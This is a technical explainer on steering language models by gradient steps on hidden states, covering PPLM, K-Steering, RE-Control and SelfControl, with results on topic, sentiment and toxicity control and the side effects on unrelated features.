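# Steering a language model by gradient steps on its hidden states, and the side effects on other features

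## What are hidden states, and what does it mean to steer them?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. As it processes the text, it stores its intermediate results in long lists of numbers called hidden states, which many papers call "activations". Steering means changing these numbers while the model runs so that the output gains or loses some attribute, such as a topic, a cheerful tone, or harmlessness. Steering leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them. Prompting changes only the input text.

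One family of steering methods uses calculus to find the direction in which a score for an attribute rises fastest, then moves the hidden states a short distance that way. The hidden states that carry a sentence's tone also carry its subject, grammar and much else, so a move chosen for one property can disturb the others. Much of the evidence on these side effects comes from a simpler technique, which adds the same precomputed vector for every input. The two techniques are easy to confuse without some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

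### From tokens to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up a starting vector for each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Most current language models pass these vectors through a transformer, a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual depth as 12 to 96 layers or more.

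A hidden state is the vector that one layer returns for one token. Every layer returns a vector of the same length as the one it received, and this length, d, is the model's dimension. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a dimension of 4,096. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta, has 126 layers and a dimension of 16,384. For a text of a thousand tokens, Gaperon computes 32,000 hidden states, which contain about 131 million numbers in total.

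Inside a layer, two components do the work. Attention brings in information from other tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" has to draw on "chicken" and "road", since "it" could refer to either. The feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both components add their output to the vector they were given, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

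h_mid = h + Attention(h and the hidden states of earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + Feedforward(h_mid)

Each component adds to a token's hidden state instead of overwriting it, so researchers call the token's column of hidden states a residual stream, a running sum that grows from layer to layer. This makes steering practical, because a vector added at layer 10 remains in the sum at layer 11 and beyond unless a later component cancels it, and every later component receives it as part of its input. The equations above omit that each component first rescales its input to a standard size, so the same added vector makes up a smaller share of the input when the hidden state is already long.

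Some steering methods intervene in attention. Here, the layer multiplies each token's hidden state by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. Because later tokens are excluded, the keys and values of old tokens never change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache is a second place to steer, because altering a stored key or value changes what every later token draws from that point in the text.

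### From the last hidden state to the next word

Only the last token's position has access to the whole text, so the prediction comes from there. The model multiplies the final hidden state at that position by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits u into probabilities:

p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

A later draft of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

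If we now add 1 to the logit for "your" and leave the other three unchanged, the probability of "your" rises from 0.15 to 0.32. The probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.35, even though its logit is the same. Because the probabilities must sum to one, changing a single logit changes every word's probability.

KL divergence measures such a shift as the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, weighted by one of the distributions. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. Here it is 0.094 when weighted by the new distribution and 0.078 when weighted by the old one, so the order matters.

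Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability the model assigns to the text, taken to the nth root to correct for the text's length of n tokens. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens. Steering papers often use a second model's perplexity on the steered text as a proxy for fluency. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

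### Gradients with respect to a hidden state

Suppose some function s gives a score to a hidden state h. The gradient of s at h is a vector of d numbers, each of which gives the rate at which the score would change if the corresponding entry of h rose slightly. Interpretability researchers use gradients in much this way; Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient with respect to the input vectors as a measure of the model's sensitivity to each of them. For a small move δ,

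s(h + δ) ≈ s(h) + ∇s(h) · δ

Among all moves of length ε, the one along the gradient makes the right-hand side largest. That is the normalised gradient step:

δ = ε ∇s(h) / ‖∇s(h)‖

with a predicted rise in the score of ε‖∇s(h)‖. The length ε is the step size. The approximation is good only near h, which is the reason for keeping the step short.

Training a model also uses gradients computed by backpropagation, which works backwards from a score through the network, but it adjusts the weights rather than the hidden states. The score in training is a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. An optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over a large batch of text, and the new weights apply to every later input. Gradient steering keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the hidden states for one text, and the adjustment does not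 carry over to later texts.

The score itself comes from an attribute model, which can be any differentiable function that rates how far the hidden states or the output show the attribute. It might be a small neural network that takes hidden states as input, or the total probability that the language model gives to a list of words on the desired topic. The simplest kind is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects hidden states from texts with and without the attribute, labels them, and fits a logistic regression, as in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024):

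P(attribute | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a vector of d learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about what a network represents by the strength of the evidence, and they put a successful probe near the bottom. A claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. This matters in practice for steering, because a step can raise a probe's score without changing the text the model produces.

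### Properties as directions

A linear probe responds to h only through w · h, that is, to how far h extends along one direction. That such simple probes often work fits a broader idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, spell out. On this view each property, or feature, has its own direction in the space of hidden states, and the hidden state is a weighted sum:

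h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The number f₁ is the strength of the first feature, and w₁ is its feature direction. In the best-known example, which uses word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". If hidden states work like this, steering toward a feature means adding more of its direction.

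A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a model trained on a large part of the written web may well represent far more features than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, usually by a little, so moving a hidden state along one direction also moves it slightly along others.

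Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were almost always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was rarely present, it stored additional features along overlapping directions, with some error in recovering them. This worked because rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other.

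Overlap alone no longer satisfies the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt. They also require that a single decoder from a stated class of functions can recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. Whether the definition is met can depend on the class. For example, if two rare features are stored in one dimension, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

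It is less clear how much of this carries over to full-sized language models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They also thought that individual neurons with a clean meaning were rare in large language models, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to pick out meaningful directions. That result concerns neurons inside the feedforward networks, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately and so gives the individual numbers a special status. Most steering happens in the residual stream, which has no such function acting on it. There is less reason to expect its individual numbers to line up with features, so anyone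 who steers there still has to find a direction.

### A fixed vector or a fresh gradient

The commonest way to find one is to subtract averages. Collect hidden states at a chosen layer from texts that show the attribute and from texts that lack it, then take the difference between the two means:

v = mean(h with the attribute) − mean(h without it)

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) produces a steering vector v from only 50 synthetic samples of each kind. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) formulates steering as replacing the hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is computed before the user types anything and is the same for every input.

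*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which computes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. The researchers ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, subtracted the second set from the first, and multiplied the result by a chosen coefficient. They then added this vector to the hidden states at the start of a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues displayed the most compelling of three attempts, so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence of its reliability. Later variants average over many pairs, which produces more robust vectors, according to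 *From Weights to Activations* (2026).

None of this needs backpropagation, so it runs on any machine that can run the model and gives access to its hidden states. A gradient step takes more computation because the software has to run the model forward, score the result with the attribute model, and backpropagate from the score to the hidden states, typically for each new token. Plug and Play Language Models, which Turner and colleagues cite as an early antecedent of their own work, steers this way. Computing the direction during generation lets it suit the current text. For example, the change that makes a restaurant review more positive may differ from the one that makes a line of dialogue more positive.

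Gradient steering is equivalent to adding a fixed vector when the attribute model is a linear probe on the hidden state being edited and the step length is fixed. The gradient of log P(attribute | h) is then (1 − P)w, whose length depends on h but whose direction is always w, so a step of fixed length moves every hidden state by the same vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* includes a probe's weights among its fixed steering vectors. The gradient's direction varies with the input only when the attribute model is nonlinear, or when further layers of the language model lie between the edited hidden state and the score.

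A method described as using gradients may use them only to find a steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces the field back to work by Subramani and colleagues in 2022, who started from random vectors and used gradient descent to find ones that would make a frozen model produce a chosen sentence. Once such a vector is found, someone can add it to any input without computing another gradient. Side effects measured with a fixed vector are good evidence about a gradient step to the extent that the two change the hidden state in a similar direction and by a similar amount.

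## How does a small gradient step push the output toward an attribute?

For a small move δ, the straight-line estimate of the change in the score is g · δ, where g is the gradient at the hidden state h. Writing this product in terms of lengths and an angle shows why the gradient is the best direction to move in:

g · δ = ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the move and the gradient. For moves of a given length ε, only the angle is left to choose. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the move points along the gradient, which gives the normalised step εg/‖g‖ and its gain of about ε‖g‖. A move at right angles to the gradient gains nothing, and a move in the opposite direction loses as much as the best one gains.

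In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, the cosine between the gradient and a randomly chosen direction is typically about 1/64 in size. A random step changes the score about 1/64 as much as a gradient step of the same length, and it lowers the score half the time. A short step along the gradient can therefore shift the score a good deal, even if a step of that length would barely change it in most other directions. This linear estimate ignores curvature, so its error grows roughly with the square of the step size ε.

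### A worked example

Take a hidden state with only three entries, h = (0, 0, 1), and a logistic probe with weights w = (3, 4, 0) and no constant. Here w · h = 0, so the probe gives the attribute a probability of p = σ(0) = 0.5. The score to raise is log p. Its gradient is (1 − p)w = (1.5, 2, 0), which has length 2.5, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). With ε = 0.1, the step is (0.06, 0.08, 0), and the result is:

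h′ = (0.06, 0.08, 1)

w · h′ = 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5

p′ = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62

The straight-line estimate of the rise in log p is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The actual rise is 0.22, because log p flattens as p approaches 1. A step of the same length along only the first entry would raise p to just 0.57, and a step along the third entry would leave p at 0.5, because the probe's weight on that entry is zero.

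### What normalising changes

Suppose the probe already gives the attribute a probability of 0.99. The gradient of log p is then (0.03, 0.04, 0), with a length of 0.05, one-fiftieth of its length at p = 0.5. If each step were 0.04 times the gradient, it would be 0.1 long at p = 0.5 but only 0.002 long here, so the steering would weaken as p approached 1. A normalised step is 0.1 long in both cases and adds 0.5 to w · h, which raises p from 0.50 to 0.62 in the first case and from 0.990 to 0.994 in the second.

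The difference between normalised and unnormalised steps adds up over repeated steps. Starting from p = 0.5, ten unnormalised steps raise p to 0.91 and move the hidden state by 0.45. Ten normalised steps raise p to 0.993 and move it by 1.0, the length of the original hidden state. Normalising lets the user know in advance how far each step will go, but the steps continue at full strength after the attribute is present, unless something else stops them.

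Normalising the gradient also makes the step the same whether the score is p, log p or w · h. These scores all rise together, so their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length.

Raising the score does not necessarily change what the model writes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that estimates, before a model answers a question, whether the answer will be correct. Steering along the gradient of a probe's score did not consistently change how often the model succeeded on new questions, nor did six other ways of choosing a direction. The evaluations were small, but the author points out that any probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the property of interest.

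### Plug and Play Language Models

In December 2019 a team from Uber AI, Caltech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology applied gradient steps to GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, in its version with 345 million parameters. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, called the method PPLM and started from Bayes' rule:

p(text | attribute) ∝ p(attribute | text) × p(text)

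The attribute model supplies the first factor on the right, and the unmodified language model supplies the second. Drawing text from their product is hard. *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), the Uber team's plain-language account, notes that generating sentences until one happens to be about politics could take exponentially long. PPLM instead moves the model's internal state, before each new token, toward values that make both factors high.

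What it moves is the key-value cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Later predictions depend on the earlier text only through this cache, so it is the only thing that has to change. For each new token, the software backpropagates from the attribute score to the cache, changes the cache, runs the model again, and samples a token from the new distribution. If H is the cache and ΔH is the change to it, which starts at zero, each update is

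ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(attribute | H + ΔH)

Each update has length α‖g‖^(1−γ), where g is the gradient, α is the step size and γ controls how strongly the method normalises the gradient. With γ = 0 the update is α times the raw gradient, and with γ = 1 it is a normalised step of length α. Dathathri and colleagues used γ = 1 and ten updates per token when a classifier supplied the score. For sentiment they set α to 0.03, so the ten updates for a single token could change each layer's part of the cache by up to 0.3.

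The topic experiments used γ = 1.5, three updates per token and α = 0.01. The denominator used the largest gradient length so far in the passage instead of the current one, so an update was smaller whenever the gradient was below that maximum. The stated reason was that a passage on a topic needs a topical word somewhere, not at every position.

PPLM normalises each layer's gradient separately. When γ = 1, every layer's keys and values move the same distance α, however weakly the score depends on that layer, so the whole cache of an L-layer model moves α√L. This is the steepest step if each layer can move at most α. If only the total distance were limited to α√L, the steepest step would generally move the layers with stronger gradients further.

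Small steps can also add up to a large change over a paragraph, because the altered cache is the starting point for the next token and the same keys and values can be updated repeatedly. When steering toward a topic, PPLM alters only the five most recent positions, so each position receives at most 15 updates. When steering sentiment, it alters the whole cache, so the keys and values for the opening words receive another ten updates for every token that follows.

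Two further controls, a KL penalty and a mix of the old and new output distributions, keep the text close to what the unsteered model would produce. Uber reports that without them, steering for positivity can result in strings such as "great great great great great".

### Scores from word lists and classifiers

PPLM's simplest attribute model needs no training. The user lists words on a topic, and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model gives them as the next token:

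log p(attribute | text) = log(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k)

The seven topics in the experiments each had such a list. The one for space contains 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut".

The gradient of this score is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual log-probabilities, where each word's weight is its share of the list's total probability. If the list contains only "sport", with a probability of 0.009, and "classify", with 0.001, then "sport" gets nine tenths of the weight. *PPLM Revisited* (2022), a reproduction study in the ICLR Blog Track, found this imbalance in practice. Given a list containing "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", PPLM wrote mostly about sport. When the researchers gave the rarer words extra weight in the sum, the samples became more technical, though the study shows only a handful of examples.

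The steps also raise the probability of words that are not on the list. In one passage steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first listed word. Dathathri and colleagues attributed this to changing the hidden representation instead of boosting the listed words directly. They compared PPLM with weighted decoding, which multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11 and did not change the cache. In head-to-head judgements, annotators found 35.7% of the weighted decoding texts on topic, against 47.8% of the PPLM texts. PPLM also had the advantage of choosing among several samples.

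For attributes that a word list captures poorly, such as sentiment, PPLM uses a single-layer linear classifier. The classifier takes the average of the language model's final outputs over the text so far, and it has only 1,025 parameters per class. Although the classifier is linear, PPLM is not equivalent to adding a fixed steering vector, because most of the language model lies between the cache and the classifier.

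The classifier should also score the text with the next token included, but the model has not chosen that token yet. Choosing one at random would break the chain of derivatives, since a small change in the cache usually leaves the chosen token the same and occasionally switches it to another. PPLM instead feeds in the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.4 times that of "bad". This makes every operation differentiable, but the averaged vector corresponds to no actual word, and the estimate is biased because the network's output for it differs from the average of the outputs for the separate tokens. The alternatives that Dathathri and colleagues considered would have converged more slowly.

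### How well it worked on topic and sentiment

For the topic experiment, Dathathri and colleagues generated 420 texts with each of four procedures, covering seven topics and 20 openings such as "The issue focused on". The first procedure was plain GPT-2. The second generated ten samples at a time from plain GPT-2, discarded repetitive ones, and kept the highest-scoring. The third and fourth repeated the first two with gradient steps added. Nine professional annotators compared the texts in pairs without knowing which procedure had produced them, and could answer that both or neither fitted the topic. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5. The sentiment experiment used 15 openings and two targets, very positive and very negative.

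| Procedure | On topic | Fluency | Correct sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Plain GPT-2, reranked | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steps | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient steps, reranked | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, the gradient steps produced nearly all of the improvement and lowered fluency by 0.21 points. The 46.9% before reranking is uncertain, because the appendix's figures by topic average only about 34%. Space (4.7%) and computers (5.8%) pull that average down, but those two numbers may be misprints, since they rise to 45.0% and 64.4% after reranking. The reranked figures by topic do agree with their total, and they range from 27.2% for military to 69.4% for politics.

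The evidence for gradient steps is weaker for sentiment. Reranking, which picks the best of several unsteered samples, gave slightly more texts with the right sentiment than gradient steps did, and annotators rated the reranked texts as much more fluent. Gradient steps raised the success rate for positive text from 3.7% to 41.5%, but for negative text only from 34.8% to 37.8%. For clickbait style, gradient steps alone lowered the success rate from 36.3% to 33.3%. Combining them with reranking did far better than either method alone on both sentiments and on clickbait, so the steps evidently made strong examples more common even where the average text improved little.

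Under gradient steps for sentiment, human fluency ratings fell by 0.75 points, but average perplexity, the automatic measure of fluency, improved slightly from 42.1 to 41.8. ICLR Blog Track found a similar conflict after trying 400 combinations of PPLM's settings on word-list steering. Larger steps were associated with lower perplexity but also with more repetition, probably because repetitive text is easy to predict.

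The range of useful step sizes was narrow. Dathathri and colleagues show single samples steered toward science from the opening "The potato". With the step size α at 0.001 or below, the text reads like an encyclopedia entry on the plant. At 0.01, the setting in the main topic experiment, it mentions researchers at Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05, it collapses into repetitions of the word "experiment". Unlikely pairings of opening and topic needed an α of 0.02 or 0.03, and some of those samples were close to collapse. A text about pizza, steered toward space, includes the phrase "space listings on the space site space.space".

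Others have reproduced the topic control only in part. In an ICLR Blog Track test of the published code with the prompt "The potato" and the military word list, one of three texts contained a military word. After tuning, all three did, but without any real connection to potatoes. *FUDGE* (2021) reports a larger test in which annotators judged 45% of PPLM's texts to be on topic, close to the original result, with a fluency of 4.05.

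FUDGE, which that paper introduces, reached 74% in the same comparison, with a fluency of 4.16. It adjusts next-token probabilities using a predictor of whether the finished text will have the attribute, and does not change the hidden states. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) lists it with GeDi and DExperts, two other methods that steer through output probabilities. FUDGE's result counts against Dathathri and colleagues' general conclusion that shifting hidden states works better than reweighting the output. They drew that conclusion from beating weighted decoding, which may have been a weak example of reweighting.

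FUDGE was also faster, taking 15 minutes to generate 420 texts where PPLM, with its repeated backpropagation, took a few hours.

### Steering away from toxic text

PPLM reduces an attribute by moving the hidden states against the gradient that would increase it. Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on comments labelled for toxicity, then tested the method on two kinds of prompt, sampling 50 texts for each prompt. Four volunteers marked the texts as toxic or not. Ten of the prompts were adversarial triggers, which are strings of words optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. The share of texts marked toxic for these ten prompts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%.

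The other three prompts were ordinary words naming an ethnic or religious group. The number of toxic texts fell from 5 to 3 for "Asians" and from 6 to 2 for "Jews", but rose from 4 to 5 for "Blacks". None of these changes was statistically significant, and with so few toxic texts, only a very large effect would have been detectable with 50 samples per prompt. The experiment provides strong evidence that PPLM can counter deliberately chosen triggers, but little evidence about its effect on ordinary prompts.

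*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced 100,000 sentence openings from the web and tested PPLM on 10,000 of them, again with GPT-2. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the continuations for toxicity. PPLM reduced the estimated chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 0.88 to 0.49 for toxic prompts, and from 0.48 to 0.17 for non-toxic ones. The researchers tested fewer prompts with PPLM than with other methods because each text took 14 seconds to generate, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

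The effect was smaller on a larger model. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, applied PPLM to a model with 1.4 billion parameters and used the same measure. The chance fell from 0.87 to 0.76 for toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.25 for non-toxic ones. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) found a reduction of only 3.15 points on GPT-2 Large, along with more repetition, even though the classifier used to steer PPLM also produced the final scores. These tests differ in models and settings, and the last also uses a different measure, so no single factor explains the gap between them. They do show that the drop from 63.6% to 4.6% on adversarial triggers is a poor predictor of PPLM's effect elsewhere.

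### Changes outside the measured attribute

The topic and sentiment experiments measured the intended attribute, fluency, perplexity and the variety of phrases. A steered text could do well on all of these and still differ from the unsteered one in subject, accuracy or point of view. In the potato sample at α = 0.01, steering toward science produced a fluent warning that potatoes have "many harmful health issues". This text counts as a success if it is on topic and reads well, even though the steering was meant only to make the topic scientific.

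Another sample suggests how such changes can arise. Dathathri and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on movie reviews. When they steered GPT-2 toward positivity from the opening "The food is awful", it went on to praise a rock musical. They took success on openings unrelated to films as a sign that the method generalises, and I agree. But the classifier had learned what positive movie reviews look like, so its gradient may also have pushed the output toward the language of reviews. One sample is not enough to show this, and their evaluation did not test for it.

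Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested for this kind of side effect in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They ran PPLM on the same size of GPT-2 and measured how well the steered model predicted existing non-toxic tweets. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Some of the overall rise probably comes from training the classifier on news-site comments instead of tweets. They traced the disparity to the training labels. Many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity, and PPLM then steers away from such mentions as well as from toxicity.

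Even if the gradient step matched the derivation exactly and raised the classifier's score as efficiently as possible, it would still reduce mentions of minorities, because the classifier scores text that mentions them as more toxic. A shorter step would reduce this harm only by weakening the steering too.

A small average change in a model's predictions does not rule out a problem like this. Welbl and colleagues analyze a related technique, which generates texts and discards those that a classifier rejects. They prove that if the filter accepts at least one text in ten, it raises the average loss on 100-token documents by at most 0.023 per token, even if the classifier rejects every text that mentions a woman. The proof does not cover PPLM, but Welbl and colleagues warn that the same concern applies to it. They also found that their detoxification methods barely changed annotators' ratings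 of the text's grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt, so ratings of general quality may also do little to reveal such a problem.

A more direct test is to ask the model about unrelated properties before and after steering. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports this test on models that answer questions about images, using fixed directions from linear probes instead of fresh gradients. Steering with a conventional probe across the full set of attributes flipped 6.2% of the yes-or-no answers about unrelated attributes.

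## How do newer methods compute and apply the gradient?

Methods published since 2024 change one or more parts of PPLM's procedure: the score they differentiate, the hidden states they move, the number of steps, and whether they normalise each step. These choices determine how much computation the methods need and how closely the direction of a step reflects what the model goes on to write.

### Same-layer and carried-back gradients

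Suppose a researcher wants to edit the hidden state h at a middle layer. One option is to train a classifier c on hidden states from that layer and step along ∇c(h). Backpropagation then runs only through the classifier. The other option is to score something further on, such as the next-token probabilities, and carry the gradient back through the layers in between. If F stands for those layers, s for the score, and J for the matrix of F's derivatives at h, the two gradients are:

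same-layer: ∇c(h)

carried-back: Jᵀ ∇s(F(h))

Only the carried-back gradient contains J, so only it depends on how the later layers use h. For example, a hidden state might have two entries that are both higher in polite texts, so that a classifier gives politeness a logit of h₁ + h₂. The later layers might use the first entry to choose polite words and the second to choose verb tense. A same-layer step of length 0.1 would then be (0.071, 0.071). It would have 71% of the effect on politeness of the carried-back step (0.1, 0), and it would also shift the tense.

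Backpropagating the gradient through the model avoids this mistake but can still cause side effects, because the gradient includes any change to the hidden states that raises the score. PPLM uses backpropagation, and it still steered text away from mentions of minorities.

The same-layer gradient takes much less computation. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced K-Steering, which uses a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units. In a model of dimension 4,096, running this classifier takes about 1.1 million multiplications per token, and backpropagating through it takes about as many again. A forward pass through a language model with 7 billion weights takes about 7 billion multiplications per token.

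### What the score measures

K-Steering uses a single non-linear classifier for several attributes. Oozeer and colleagues built two datasets to test it. TONEBANK has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in six tones, such as "expert" or "casual". DEBATEMIX has 978 debate questions and ten rhetorical styles, such as "Appeal to Precedent". The user picks some attributes to add and others to avoid, and the software moves the hidden states in the direction that lowers

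L = mean logit of the attributes to avoid − mean logit of the attributes to add

The same classifier works for any combination of attributes. Methods with fixed vectors usually average one vector per attribute, which weakens each one. For example, averaging three vectors at right angles to each other leaves only a third of each.

Oozeer and colleagues trained the classifier on the hidden state at the last position of each text, but K-Steering applies it at every position. K-Steering therefore computes most of its gradients on a kind of hidden state that was not in the classifier's training data.

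Some attributes are hard to label from a hidden state. Whether a response is helpful, for example, may be clear only once it is complete. RE-Control, the method that Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, uses a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences to score finished responses. A smaller network, the value function V, learns to predict that score from the hidden state at each token. The unsteered model writes one response to each training prompt, and V learns from these targets:

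target for V at the last token = the reward for the finished response

target for V at any earlier token = V at the next token

Training passes information about the end of the response back to earlier tokens. RE-Control can therefore use a same-layer gradient, which takes little compute, and still account for how the response is likely to continue. However, the value function V predicts how the unsteered model would continue, so its predictions may be less reliable for hidden states that steering has already changed.

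The training requires a lot of data and storage. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, point out that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts for one of its two datasets. If every response reached the 128-token limit, the hidden states would fill about 370 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) changed only the training of the value function in their successor method, *Pref-CTRL*. Their datasets contain pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, and RE-Control makes no direct use of the pairing. Pref-CTRL adds two terms to the training loss, both computed at the last token of a response:

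margin term = −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected))

regulariser = (V(generated) − V(preferred))²

The margin term pushes the two values apart in the right order. The regulariser keeps the values of the model's own responses close to those of the preferred ones, so that V is less likely to assign extreme scores.

SelfControl needs no trained scorer at all. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, have the model write a response and then append a question such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?" The score is

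S = σ(log P(Yes) − log P(No))

The software backpropagates the gradient of S through the whole model to the keys and values of the original prompt. It changes these keys and values, generates new responses, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats.

SelfControl holds the response fixed while it computes the gradient, so the gradient measures how changing the prompt's keys and values would alter the model's evaluation of text it has already generated. An edit could raise the score S just by making "Yes" a more likely answer to any question. Showing that SelfControl changes the text itself requires outside measures, such as an independent toxicity classifier.

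### Which hidden states move

In its basic form, K-Steering edits the residual stream at one layer and at every position. In Oozeer and colleagues' algorithm, L also averages over positions, which they say lets the steering take account of the whole text. But the classifier processes each position separately, so the average only divides each position's gradient by the number of positions and doesn't combine information between them. With the other settings unchanged, doubling the length of the text therefore halves the size of each step.

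Later layers can partly undo an edit made at one layer, so Oozeer and colleagues also tried editing all layers with the gradient of a non-linear classifier trained at layer 14. They compared it with contrastive activation addition (CAA), a standard form of the fixed difference-of-means vector. GPT-4o mini judged the texts. The steering score runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of successful texts times their average strength, with incoherent texts counted as failures. Across six pairs of debate styles, each method scored higher on two and they tied on the other two, with most scores near 0.8. The classifier therefore had no clear advantage over a fixed vector when all layers were edited.

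RE-Control edits only the final hidden state. If o is that state, u is the edit and W is the unembedding matrix, the new logits are

W(o + u) = Wo + Wu

The edit therefore amounts to adding Wu to the logits of the current token. It does not enter the key-value cache, so it can affect later tokens only through the token that the model picks. In the version of RE-Control that Kong and colleagues tested, the edit thus changes only the current token's probabilities, although they suggest that the method benefits from editing hidden states, which they consider more flexible. This version is closer to FUDGE, which reweights the output, than to PPLM.

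SelfControl changes the cache by editing the prompt's keys and values at every layer before the final response begins, so the edit can influence every word of that response. Cai and colleagues found that the layers that changed most depended on the goal. They were mostly the last layers for hiding private information and mostly early ones for improving reasoning.

### How many steps, and how long

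K-Steering updates the hidden state by

h ← h − αγᵏ∇L, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

where α sets the strength and γ, which is below 1, makes each step smaller than the one before. If γ were 0.9 and the gradient kept the same length, ten steps would cover 6.5 times the distance of the first.

K-Steering does not normalise the gradient, so α scales the gradient instead of setting the length of the step. This makes settings hard to transfer between layers. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, the best α was 0.7 for a classifier trained at layer 4, but 4.5 at layer 14 and 25 at layer 27.

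Oozeer and colleagues compared many small steps with a few large ones on the same model. They steered toward "Empirical Grounding" and away from "Straw Man Reframing". With α at 1 or below, the steering score kept improving for up to ten steps. The best results came from two steps with α at 2.6 or 3.0. With α above 3, extra steps soon made the text incoherent, and the score fell to zero.

For six pairs of styles, they also searched for the best combination of α and number of steps. In five of the six, that combination scored within 0.07 of the best single large step. When steering toward "Appeal to Precedent" and away from "Burden of Proof Shift", for example, six steps with α = 0.6 scored 0.77, while one step with α = 3.8 scored 0.81.

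The classifier's structure helps explain why the results are so similar. Its hidden units use the function max(0, x), so each logit is piecewise linear and its gradient is constant within each piece. Several small steps inside one piece therefore add up to the same move as one longer step. Recomputing the gradient makes a difference only after the hidden state has crossed into another piece, and each extra step requires another pass through the classifier.

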